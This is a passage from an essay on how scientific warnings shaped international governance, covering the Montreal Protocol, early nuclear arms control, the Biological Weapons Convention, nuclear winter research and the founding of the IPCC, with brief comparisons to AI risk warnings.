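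All this happened before anybody had observed a loss of ozone. The theory was enough to justify giving up the chemicals in spray cans, a use that most people thought trivial and could easily replace, but not in refrigerators. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to regulate the remaining uses, after the National Academy of Sciences had forecast an eventual ozone loss of 16 percent. The industry formed a lobby group to oppose regulation, and the Academy cut its forecast to between 2 and 4 percent in its next reports. The Reagan administration was reluctant to make new rules, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. By the middle of the decade, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had made up for the loss of the American spray-can market.

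### From Vienna to Montreal

Until then, governments had relied on separate national reports, and often on their own manufacturers. The chief American negotiator, Benedick (2005), told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that company executives had sat on European delegations. He recalled once coming across an official European Community instruction typed on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem.

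In 1984 NASA and several other American, European and United Nations bodies began a joint assessment. About 150 scientists from various countries spent more than a year on it and produced three volumes of nearly 1,100 pages. Benedick thought that governments with such opposed positions could not have reached a deal without common data. American scientists led the work, but foreign participation and UN sponsorship made the assessment harder to dismiss as American.

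Governments adopted the first treaty, the Vienna Convention, in March 1985, before the results were in. It was a framework treaty that committed members to cooperate in research and exchange data but set no limits on CFCs. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had proposed a worldwide ban on most spray-can uses, while the European Community, whose companies had plenty of spare production capacity, preferred a cap on that capacity. Each side was proposing a rule it already largely met, and they agreed only to keep negotiating.

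Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen about 40 percent below its level in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish because the figures seemed implausible. Satellites had also passed over the station, but their computers were set to reject readings so far below the models' predictions. No model had forecast an "ozone hole", and for two years scientists argued over whether chlorine or some natural process caused it.

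Talks on binding limits began in December 1986. The Americans wanted a freeze followed by deep cuts, and the Europeans wanted little more than a cap. On 16 September 1987 two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol. It required industrialised members to cut CFCs to half their 1986 level by 1998 and to freeze halons, related compounds that firefighters use, from 1992. Developing countries had ten more years to comply. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and it set up expert panels to review the evidence regularly so that members could change the limits.

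The evidence was still thin in September 1987. Benedick told the senators that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live, and that the few available readings of ultraviolet radiation at ground level had fallen. An expedition was in Antarctica while the diplomats settled the text. Its first results, which linked the ozone hole to high levels of chlorine, came out about two weeks after the signing.

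DuPont changed its position twice. In June 1986 two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence using models like those in the international assessments. They concluded that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in nearly every scenario. In a letter dated 26 September 1986, DuPont announced that it supported a protocol to limit world emissions, though it still saw no immediate hazard. The company thought substitutes could be on the market in about five years if the incentives were right.

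DuPont made the second change in less than a month. In a letter to US senators on 4 March 1988, its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote that the evidence did not point to "the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", as quoted in Greenpeace's critical case study *Du Pont*. In mid-March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent. Three weeks after Heckert's letter, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, according to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*. The company gave no timetable, as the Los Angeles Times noted the following month in *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*.

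### What moved the governments

Drawing on more than 35 interviews in four countries, Haas argues in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) that an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials influenced both the timing and the strictness of the ozone rules. In his account, they did so mainly by winning over the United States and DuPont, which changed the situation for every other government and company.

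The case for this is strongest inside DuPont. McFarland was an atmospheric scientist whom it had hired in the early 1980s, and he reached his conclusion using the research community's own methods. The case is weaker for the American government. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a list of members based on Haas's work, includes Molina, Rowland and Farman, but also Benedick and his superior at the State Department, John Negroponte. If the chief negotiator belonged to the community, then the community influenced the American position almost by definition. Haas would need to show that the scientists changed officials' minds, rather than that officials who already agreed with them were in charge.

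Farman and his colleagues worked in Britain, yet its government was among the most reluctant in Europe to accept stricter controls, so having good scientists in a country was not enough. The three-country committee that first drew up the European position could support stricter controls only after Britain's turn on it had ended. Haas's emphasis on posts and access may explain the difference between Britain and the United States. American ozone scientists had allies in the EPA and the State Department, while European officials depended more on industry.

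Grundmann gives more weight to the ozone hole. Benedick says that most scientists treated it as an anomaly during the talks, and it was officially off the agenda in Montreal. Grundmann thinks it changed the negotiations anyway, by turning a forecast about the next century into something people could see in a coloured satellite picture. The word "hole" also helped, because it suggested a puncture, whereas people had spent the previous decade worrying about a "thinning" of the ozone layer.

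The timing supports Grundmann, because the talks had been stuck before 1985 and moved quickly afterwards. The evidence about DuPont is mixed. *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone*, a short newsletter item by Montague, reports that a company spokesman mentioned the Antarctic losses when explaining the new policy. But the letter of September 1986 does not mention the hole. It cites the renewed growth in production, and even repeats that measurements showed no persistent change in global ozone. The hole probably did more to convince DuPont that regulation was coming than that CFCs were dangerous.

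Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont was also following its interests. Because of the spray-can ban, American producers had too many factories, were getting low prices, and had lost about a fifth of the world market. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much as the common CFCs, and few competitors had the skill to make them. Customers would not pay that price while CFCs remained available, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. According to Falkner (2005), *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, DuPont spent about 70 million dollars on substitutes in the late 1970s, which gave it a head start. The EPA projected that CFC shortages would also bring the five American producers a windfall of about seven billion dollars, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*.

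Profit explains why DuPont could accept a treaty, but not the timing of its decisions. The market for CFCs had been poor for years before DuPont accepted the idea of a treaty in 1986, and its chairman was still defending CFCs on 4 March 1988, the same month the company abandoned them. New evidence fits the timing of both decisions better. DuPont's 1975 promise also mattered, because the company had said publicly what kind of evidence would make it stop.

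American power also helped. Senators introduced bills in 1987 to control CFCs at home, and Benedick agreed at a hearing that these had strengthened his position in negotiations abroad. American companies that expected strict domestic rules wanted their foreign rivals to face the same ones. But the U.S. government was divided over what to seek. In March 1987 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Questions to Be Raised At DPC Meeting* (1987), written for a White House policy council, noted that only six to eight countries had ratified the Vienna Convention and asked how anyone could set the size and timing of cuts. President Reagan sided with the negotiators that June. Haas's theory is meant to explain why the United States made its demands, many of which its power helped it to win.

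Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta proposed a simpler account in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*. Countries push for controls when pollution threatens them badly and cutting it is cheap, and they resist when the threat is small and cuts are expensive. This fits an Indian diplomat's remark to Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution", since skin cancer was mostly a worry for fair-skinned populations and India still needed cheap refrigerators. But no government could have known that ozone loss threatened it without the chemists' earlier work, even if national interest then decided who supported the treaty.

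A deeper objection to Haas is that agreement on the science did not settle the policy. Cicerone told Congress that if the models were wrong by a factor of two, the danger could be half or twice as large. Industry took this uncertainty as a reason to wait, while Rowland took it as a reason to act. Choosing between these responses depends on who bears the burden of proof, not on the chemistry, and Congress had largely settled that question for the United States in 1977.

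Karen Litfin, in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), emphasises the people who took scientific findings to the negotiators, whom she calls knowledge brokers. Many of them worked for the EPA. They shifted attention from model predictions of ozone loss, which kept changing, to the amount of chlorine building up in the air, which was much easier to calculate. A freeze on production looked inadequate by that measure, because chlorine would keep accumulating unless output fell by about 85 percent. The same science now supported a much stricter policy. Litfin's brokers resemble the officials in Haas's community, but she disagrees with him, mainly over whether the knowledge had a fixed meaning before the brokers presented it.

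### Ozone and forests

All these accounts concern a treaty that succeeded. In a 2003 article, Radoslav Dimitrov compared ozone with deforestation, on which governments negotiated for years but never agreed on a binding convention. He distinguished between knowledge of a problem's extent, its causes and its consequences.

The extent and causes of deforestation were better understood than those of ozone depletion. Governments had plenty of data on how much forest was disappearing, and they agreed that people were responsible. But they lacked reliable information on how felling trees in one country harmed people in another. According to official assessments, nobody could measure the effects on the climate and biodiversity with any precision. A Brazilian negotiator could therefore insist that forests "are not global commons, they are national resources". The talks produced the United Nations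 Forum on Forests in 2000, a body with no power to make policy.

In 1987 scientists had not established how much ozone the world had lost outside Antarctica, and they disagreed about what had caused the Antarctic hole. But they knew that CFCs from any country spread through the whole atmosphere, and that a thinner ozone layer would let through more cancer-causing radiation. Dimitrov concludes that knowledge of shared, cross-border consequences matters most, because it lets each government work out what it would lose by doing nothing.

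Two cases can't prove this, since forests and CFCs differ in many other ways. A few dozen factories made CFCs, whereas millions of farmers and loggers clear land, and farmland has no substitute. Forests also lie within the territory of individual countries. Grundmann, who discusses the comparison, doubts that better knowledge would have brought a forest treaty, because opponents can use new findings as easily as supporters can. Dimitrov's condition is probably necessary for a treaty on a shared danger, but clearly not sufficient.

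Officials have difficulty calculating their own country's risk from a warning that states a danger without its mechanism. The 2023 statement on AI warns of extinction, which would affect every country, but does not explain the steps by which a system built in one country would cause it in others. Officials have to find those steps elsewhere, and whether AI researchers agree on them well enough to form an epistemic community is disputed. A mechanism also shows officials what to regulate. Molina and Rowland blamed particular compounds for ozone loss, so legislators could start by restricting their use in spray cans, and critics knew which measurements would prove the theory wrong.

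For two years, scientists did not agree on what caused the ozone hole. The hole frightened the public and made diplomats move faster, but they could not base limits on something nobody could explain. The protocol instead limited the compounds that the 1974 theory had blamed and their chemical relatives.

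## How warnings reach the few who decide: nuclear and biological weapons

A president or party leader makes the decisions about nuclear weapons, often in secret and with only a few advisers. The chemists who warned about the ozone layer could persuade many more people to act, because shoppers could stop buying spray cans and Oregon could ban them on its own. Experts who warn about nuclear weapons can appeal to the public and hope that voters, newspapers and foreign governments will press the leader. They can also try to reach the leader, or someone the leader trusts, through a private memorandum or conversation. Scientists have tried both approaches since 1945, several of them at the same time.

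### The Franck Report and the Baruch Plan

In June 1945, seven Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago wrote a secret report on how the United States should reveal the atomic bomb. James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics, chaired the group. The scientists could not appeal to the public because disclosing the report was a crime.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for long, because physicists abroad knew the basic science and nobody could monopolize the world's uranium. Other nations might need three or four years to catch up, it said. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.) The report argued that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such an agreement needed. It proposed instead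 demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

The Franck Report also argued that even if an agreement was impossible, a country expecting an arms race should delay revealing the weapon to lengthen its lead, because the race would begin as soon as the world saw it. Any agreement would require inspectors, since "no paper agreement can be sufficient" when a nation's survival depends on it. The report suggested rationing uranium ore or accounting for every pound mined.

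Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June to give to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town. He left it with an assistant. Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the Chicago work, added a note complaining that the group had ignored the lives that using the bomb might save. It is unclear whether Stimson saw the report. Szilard, another member of the group, then organised a petition, which 69 people signed in Chicago and 67 at the Oak Ridge laboratory. Neither Stimson nor President Truman saw the petition before Hiroshima. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted most of the report, remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall".

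Difficulty reaching decision-makers was only one reason the Franck Report had little effect. On 1 June, ten days before the report was finished, Stimson's advisory committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning. On 16 June, Stimson's own physicists, including Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, told him they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". When experts disagree, a leader can choose the advice that fits an existing plan.

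The idea of international control got much further after the war. In March 1946, State Department consultants including Oppenheimer proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman sent to the United Nations, presented a version of this plan in June and added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded by proposing to ban the weapons first. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

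The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes a case from Stalin's papers in which a scientist's private advice may have improved the Soviet argument but didn't change what Stalin wanted. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, who was advising the Soviet delegation, warned in October 1946 that his country's position looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. Just over two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he let his diplomats propose inspection bodies. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

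### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto and Pugwash

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll covered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in radioactive ash, and one of them died. On 9 July 1955 Russell read reporters in London a statement that Einstein had signed shortly before his death. In *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, Russell and Einstein (1955) and nine other signatories warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and asked whether mankind would renounce war. They thought it "illusory" to hope that governments could ban modern weapons without giving up war, because both sides would start making bombs again once fighting began. They would welcome an agreement to give up nuclear weapons, "though only as a first step".

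The Russell-Einstein Manifesto had eleven signatories, and they did not fully agree on its terms. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a communist, wanted to add that mankind should renounce war "as a means of settling differences between States", which would leave out revolutions and civil wars. The American geneticist Hermann Muller insisted that any reduction must be balanced and cover all armaments. Their resolution was milder than the manifesto and urged governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not further their purposes. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared something close to this in 1985, when they agreed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, but after thirty years it is hard to give the manifesto much of the credit.

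The manifesto's call for scientists to meet had clearer results. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* notes that it took two years to arrange the first full conference, which the industrialist Cyrus Eaton hosted at his retreat in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Russell wanted a world government with a monopoly on military force, but the Pugwash Conferences became a loose network of national groups. Their members met behind closed doors, spoke only for themselves and then talked to officials at home.

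This kind of work depended on officials' trust, and Eaton's admiration for the Soviet Union threatened that trust. In September 1960 he told the press that the next conference would be in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. Sachse, in *Patronage Impossible*, calls the news report the last straw. The Moscow meeting went ahead, and Jerome Wiesner, one of the Americans there, became President Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later.

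### Fallout and the test ban

Linus Pauling, an American chemist who had signed the manifesto, made a much narrower demand in his own appeal. In January 1958 he gave the UN Secretary-General a petition in which more than 9,000 scientists from 44 countries called for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. The petition fit Jurkovich's definition of a norm far better than the manifesto did, because anyone could tell which governments it concerned and what they would have to stop doing.

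Pauling could also explain how the harm occurred. A nuclear explosion in the air throws radioactive material high into the atmosphere, and rain brings it down on pastures far away. One component, strontium-90, behaves chemically like calcium, so it passes from grass into cows' milk and from milk into children's bones. Researchers in St Louis collected local children's baby teeth and reported in 1961 that the strontium in the teeth had risen with the testing.

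Pauling and officials at the US Atomic Energy Commission disagreed about how much harm fallout from nuclear tests would do. The officials stressed that fallout added very little to the radiation everyone receives from natural sources. Pauling applied that small risk to the world's population and to future generations, and concluded that the tests would cause many thousands of birth defects and cancers. The two sides could start from nearly the same figures and still disagree about whether the tests were acceptable.

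Public concern about nuclear testing reached the top of the American government. President Eisenhower's Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, warned him that the political losses from testing would outweigh "the slight military gains," according to an article carried by ZNetwork. But in June 1957 the weapons scientists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, who supported testing, told Eisenhower that further tests would produce "clean" bombs with hardly any fallout, and for a while he became less interested in a ban. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik that autumn, he brought more scientists into the White House, and they were more favorable to a ban.

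In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva and agreed that a network of about 170 stations on land could detect most tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing later that year and began to negotiate. New American data then suggested that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors on Soviet territory, but Soviet leaders regarded them as spies. The talks stalled, and testing resumed in 1961.

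Pugwash had its clearest direct effect on this problem. At its London meeting in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors, soon known as "black boxes", to reduce the need for inspectors. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev adopted the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December and offered three such stations and two or three inspections a year. Kennedy's negotiators first wanted eight to ten inspections, and later seven.

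By then Kennedy and Khrushchev had come close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and both had more reason to reach an agreement. Kennedy sent private messages to Khrushchev through Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and activist, not a scientist, who co-chaired the anti-testing group SANE. PeaceVoice's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* reports that Cousins offered to make the trip when he was at a White House meeting in November 1962.

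In July 1963 negotiators in Moscow gave up on banning underground tests, because such a ban was too hard to verify, and finished a treaty in less than two weeks. The Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect these from outside the other's territory, for instance by sampling the air for radioactive particles, so the treaty needed no on-site monitoring equipment or inspectors.

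The treaty sharply reduced fallout within a few years, although France and China refused to join and continued testing in the air. It did little to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union each conducted more underground tests after 1963 than tests of all kinds before then. Pauling had won public support by explaining what strontium did to children, but that argument did not apply to underground tests, which did not put strontium in milk.

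### What the scientists contributed

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits American experts with developing the idea of arms control, according to which enemies can agree on limits that make war less likely while both remain armed. No leader had experience of a nuclear war between two armed states, so leaders had to rely on these experts' theories about how one might start. Adler traces the experts' ideas to the Soviet Union and into the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

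He also concedes that the experts were several factions united by common opponents, which makes them a looser group than the epistemic communities Haas described. The signatories of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto wanted to abolish war because they didn't believe weapons agreements would survive a war. These arms controllers instead accepted that the two sides would keep their weapons and tried to make it less tempting to strike first.

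*Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista's history of Pugwash and similar groups, covers the Soviet side. He argues that the Soviet and American political systems gave scientists opposite problems. Few people in the Soviet Union could reach the leader, but a leader who was persuaded could change policy quickly. American scientists could easily find someone in Congress, the press or a government agency to listen, but so could their opponents, as Teller did.

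Direct access to a leader did not guarantee influence, even in Moscow. In July 1961 Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, passed Khrushchev a note arguing against new tests. Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues, and the tests went ahead that autumn.

Claims about Pugwash's influence call for some caution. In a 1972 Soviet memorandum, quoted in slides hosted by the physics institute ICTP, Mikhail Millionshchikov listed the test ban and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty among the agreements that had resulted from Pugwash proposals. But he led the Soviet Pugwash group and was reporting its achievements to his own academy. The black boxes are better evidence of influence because the idea can be traced from a meeting to a leader's letter, although no treaty included them. Scientists measured the fallout, worked out how to detect explosions and kept a conversation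 going between hostile countries. They could not persuade Soviet leaders to accept inspectors or American leaders to do without them, and it took the Cuban crisis to make both governments accept a more limited ban.

### Nixon gives up biological weapons

Russell had written to Einstein that bacteriological warfare might soon be as dangerous as the hydrogen bomb (Sundaram 2023, *Existential Risk and Science Governance*). The United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War. In February 1967 some 5,000 scientists, including 17 Nobel laureates, petitioned President Johnson to review American policy on chemical and biological weapons and to stop using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Johnson did not change the policy. Combining weapons nobody was using with chemicals the army was using every week probably weakened the petition.

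One of the organisers, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, had learned about the biological programme in 1963 as a consultant to the government's arms control agency. An officer told him that germ weapons were attractive because they were much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was a strong reason for the United States to avoid them, since a rich country with a nuclear arsenal had the most to lose if poorer countries acquired a cheap way to kill on the same scale.

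This argument was about American security, and in 1969 Meselson could make it to Henry Kissinger, whom he knew from Harvard and who had become President Nixon's national security adviser. Meselson sent him papers on the subject. The government had other reasons to reconsider. Thousands of sheep had died near an army proving ground in Utah in March 1968 after a nerve gas test, Congress was asking questions, and Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Nixon's Defense Secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review, and on 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence.

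Meselson's influence is easiest to see in the later decision on toxins, which are poisons that living things produce but chemists can sometimes synthesise. Nixon's announcement had left it unclear whether the ban covered toxins. Meselson wrote a paper on the question in January 1970 that reached Kissinger's staff, and in February Nixon renounced toxins as well. Meselson was one of several people who argued for the original ban. Laird and civilian analysts in the Pentagon wanted to end the programme because they thought the weapons had little military value.

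The low military value of biological weapons made Nixon's decision to give them up easy. Germs take days to work, the wind can carry them the wrong way, and a general can't plan an attack around them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option open, but Nixon already had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. He could act without a Senate vote, a Soviet signature or inspectors. The United States would be hardly worse off if the Soviet Union kept its biological weapons, whereas giving up nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union kept its own would have left the country much worse off.

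### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Its members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons and to destroy any they have. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares security agreements with AI in mind, describes how weak the means of checking and enforcing that promise are. Members consult one another, share information voluntarily and meet at review conferences, but the convention has no formal inspection process. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

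The Soviet Union opposed inspections, which would have been difficult anyway because a factory can grow anthrax in the same tanks it uses for vaccines. American officials did not insist on them because they considered biological weapons nearly useless and expected a cheater to gain little. That reasoning had made it safe for Nixon to give up the weapons alone, since he needed to know only whether the United States could do without them. But it was a poor basis for a treaty, whose members also need to know what others are doing in secret.

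Yuri Ovchinnikov, a molecular biologist and a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had at least as much access to political leaders as Meselson did. He used it to start a weapons programme, persuading the Soviet leadership that genetic engineering could produce better weapons. From the mid-1970s, an organisation called Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug manufacturer, employed tens of thousands of people to develop weapons from plague, anthrax, smallpox and other diseases.

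In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Meselson studied the case and for years considered their explanation plausible. In 1992 he led a team to the city, and they found that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Without inspectors, even an expert who had helped to bring about the ban could not tell whether a founding member was violating it. As Wasil and colleagues point out, defectors exposed the Soviet weapons programme, rather than the convention's own procedures.

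Governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Wasil and colleagues note that it was concerned about protecting companies' secrets. American officials also argued that inspectors would miss a hidden laboratory and give false assurance. This may be true of a small laboratory, but the Soviet program Biopreparat had large plants, and a right to visit Sverdlovsk in 1979 would have been useful.

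The convention also created no agency for biologists to work through, and the support office that members added more than thirty years later has only a handful of staff. *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* (Adler and Haas, 1992) argues that experts' influence lasts mainly through the institutions they help create. The ban still acquired some force as a norm. Soviet leaders hid their programme and lied about the deaths, which suggests that they expected condemnation.

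### Nuclear winter

Nuclear scientists made another public appeal in 1983. The year before, the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks had calculated that fires in a nuclear war could produce enough smoke to darken the sky. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan then modelled the effect on temperature. Smoke from burning cities would rise, absorb sunlight and cool the ground below. In their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war, temperatures in the middle of the continents fell to between −15 and −25°C and stayed below freezing for months. Even 100 megatons aimed at cities could cause severe cooling.

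Sagan announced the results in *Parade*, a magazine that came with American Sunday newspapers, nearly two months before the paper appeared in *Science*. Critics thought he had gone to the public too early, because the model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air over land, with no oceans, winds or seasons. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found that heat from the oceans and rain washing out smoke made the cooling much milder, closer to autumn than to winter. They still thought the effect on harvests could be grave. Sagan's reputation suffered again in 1991, when he warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt Asian agriculture, but the smoke stayed too low to do so.

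From 2007 onwards, Toon and others studied nuclear winter again with modern climate models and found that smoke could stay in the stratosphere for years. The uncertainty now lies in what happens before the smoke gets there. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture by Toon at Stanford, lists the unknowns as the likely targets, how much fuel they contain, and how much smoke rises or rains out. Explosions might kill hundreds of millions of people, and the collapse of agriculture might kill ten times as many, but Toon considers the second figure far harder to calculate.

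American and Soviet leaders both heard the warning. Reagan told an interviewer in February 1985 that many reputable scientists thought a nuclear war would have no victor, and he compared its effects to the volcanic winters of the nineteenth century. Gorbachev said in 2000 that Russian and American models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act. He was explaining arms treaties signed years earlier, which he had many other reasons to want, including the cost of the arms race. The Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that nuclear winter strengthened the case for its existing policies, deterrence and research on missile defence, so officials could accept the science without changing their plans.

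The United Nations published a study of the climatic effects of nuclear war in 1988 and did not return to the subject for decades. In November 2024 a General Assembly committee voted to set up a new scientific panel. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024) reports 144 votes in favour and three against, from France, Russia and Britain. China voted for the panel, while the United States and the other nuclear-armed states abstained. The British ambassador, Riley, said in *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear* that governments had long known the facts and that the panel could not produce new evidence. Toon's list of open questions suggests that it could, at least on how many people would starve.

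The General Assembly created the panel that December, and the Secretary-General appointed 21 experts. In *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto* (2025), the Mexican physicist who chairs the panel told governments that it had formed three working groups, one on the physical effects of explosions, one on harm to people, ecosystems and farming, and one on the consequences for economies and societies. The panel consulted governments and campaigners in New York in April 2026 and scheduled a session in Geneva for September. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), published in November with papers from the organisation's workshop on the subject, describes the UN assessment as still in progress. The panel is due to report to the General Assembly in 2027 but has no mandate to negotiate limits on weapons.

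## How a warning becomes an advisory body and a framework treaty: climate

The members of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) are states, whereas the UN's panel on nuclear war and the panel on AI that the General Assembly set up in 2025 consist of individual experts. Governments chose the IPCC's design in the late 1980s, after independent scientists had begun to suggest a treaty, and gave themselves a part in approving what the panel publishes. They later adopted a framework treaty in 1992 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, but greenhouse gas emissions kept rising.

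### Villach and Toronto

The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide from burning coal could warm the Earth, but for most of a century the evidence was too weak to worry governments. Even the first World Climate Conference, in 1979, did not ask them to act. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and an international council of scientific unions then held a series of workshops in Villach, Austria. At the 1985 workshop, the scientists agreed that global temperature would rise more in the first half of the 21st century than ever before in human history. They proposed a small task force that could, if necessary, prompt governments to consider a treaty.

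According to *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997), Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, had just brought governments together on the Vienna Convention for the ozone layer and wanted to do the same for the climate. He then sounded out the other two organisations about a treaty and wrote to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, urging action.

The three organisations set up the task force in 1986 and chose two members each. One of the six, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, later recalled that it had "no money and no muscle". The task force did not have to report to any government. A private foundation paid for two workshops in 1987, whose participants proposed that policymakers limit warming to 0.1°C per decade. Agrawala objects that scientists were not qualified to decide how much warming a society should tolerate, and that even ten years later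 the evidence for a single worldwide threshold was questionable.

Climate change reached the front pages in June 1988, during a severe American drought, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99 percent certain the warming was real. Grundmann notes that Senator Tim Wirth had timed the hearing carefully, and that Hansen's words carried extra weight because he had a reputation for caution.

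Four days after the hearing, more than 300 scientists and policymakers from 46 countries met in Toronto. The statement of the World Conference on The Changing Atmosphere (1988) described air pollution as an uncontrolled experiment whose consequences "could be second only to a global nuclear war". As a first goal, it called for cutting carbon dioxide emissions to about 20 percent below 1988 levels by 2005, half through more efficient energy use and half through changes in energy supplies. According to the statement, stabilising the amount of carbon dioxide in the air would take cuts of more than 50 percent.

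The Toronto statement called for a 20 percent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, a far more specific demand than the World Scientists' Warning made in 1992. But it said only that industrialised countries should lead and did not divide the cut among countries, so critics could not show that any particular government had failed to comply. A small group of energy experts had come up with the 20 percent figure, and no government had agreed to it. In 2005, the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about a third higher than in 1988.

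### Why governments wanted their own panel

The Toronto conference and the drought may have made more people interested in the IPCC, but they did not cause its creation. The panel first met in November 1988, five months after Toronto, but Agrawala points out that the WMO's executive council had asked in mid-1987 for an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess climate change. The Toronto statement included a request that governments support the IPCC's work. Michael Oppenheimer, an American scientist who took part in both the 1987 workshops and the Toronto conference, wrote in 1989 that Toronto had given impetus to the panel's creation, but the dates don't support this.

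The idea came mainly from Washington, where agencies could not agree on how to answer Tolba's letter. The Department of Energy refused to accept the Villach report as grounds for a treaty because government officials had not prepared it. Agrawala suspects that resentment also contributed, since the department had been running its own climate assessment and competing with Villach for the same scientists. The White House thought the evidence inconclusive and action expensive. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department liked the idea of a treaty but wanted governments to help settle the scientific disputes first.

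All sides in the U.S. government could accept a panel of governments. It gave the Department of Energy its official experts, gave the White House a reason to wait, and made an eventual treaty more likely. American officials also wanted to keep Tolba from controlling the climate talks as he had the ozone talks.

Skodvin, in *Origin and Design*, thinks the United States probably wanted more control over any decision to limit emissions. No other official body was discussing such limits in 1988, and an American chaired the IPCC's working group on policy responses. Scholars whom Skodvin cites found that the United States used the chairmanship to argue that its domestic measures were working and that further action was not urgent. According to an annotated bibliography from the American funder Open Philanthropy, the IPCC was meant to "reassert governmental control" over the scientific process.

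Other governments had their own reasons to want to take part. Limits on fossil fuels would affect whole economies, whereas the ozone treaty affected a few industries. Bolin, who became the IPCC's first chairman, told a colleague that many developing countries did not trust assessments unless their own scientists and policymakers had taken part. The Villach scientists came mostly from rich countries and spoke only for themselves. In the terms that Mitchell, Clark and their colleagues use for assessments, the Villach findings were credible, but officials in Brazil or India had no reason to think the process had been fair to them.

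Through the IPCC, climate scientists gained the kind of influence Haas had described, but they had to share control of the wording with the governments they advised.

### How the panel works

The IPCC assesses published studies and does no research of its own. Its authors are unpaid scientists who work in three groups, which now cover the physical climate, the effects of warming and ways to limit it. Member governments meet at the start of each round of reports to agree on the agenda. Governments and international organisations nominate experts, and the leaders of each working group choose the writing teams. Skodvin notes that because states nominate experts, scientific merit is not necessarily the main criterion.

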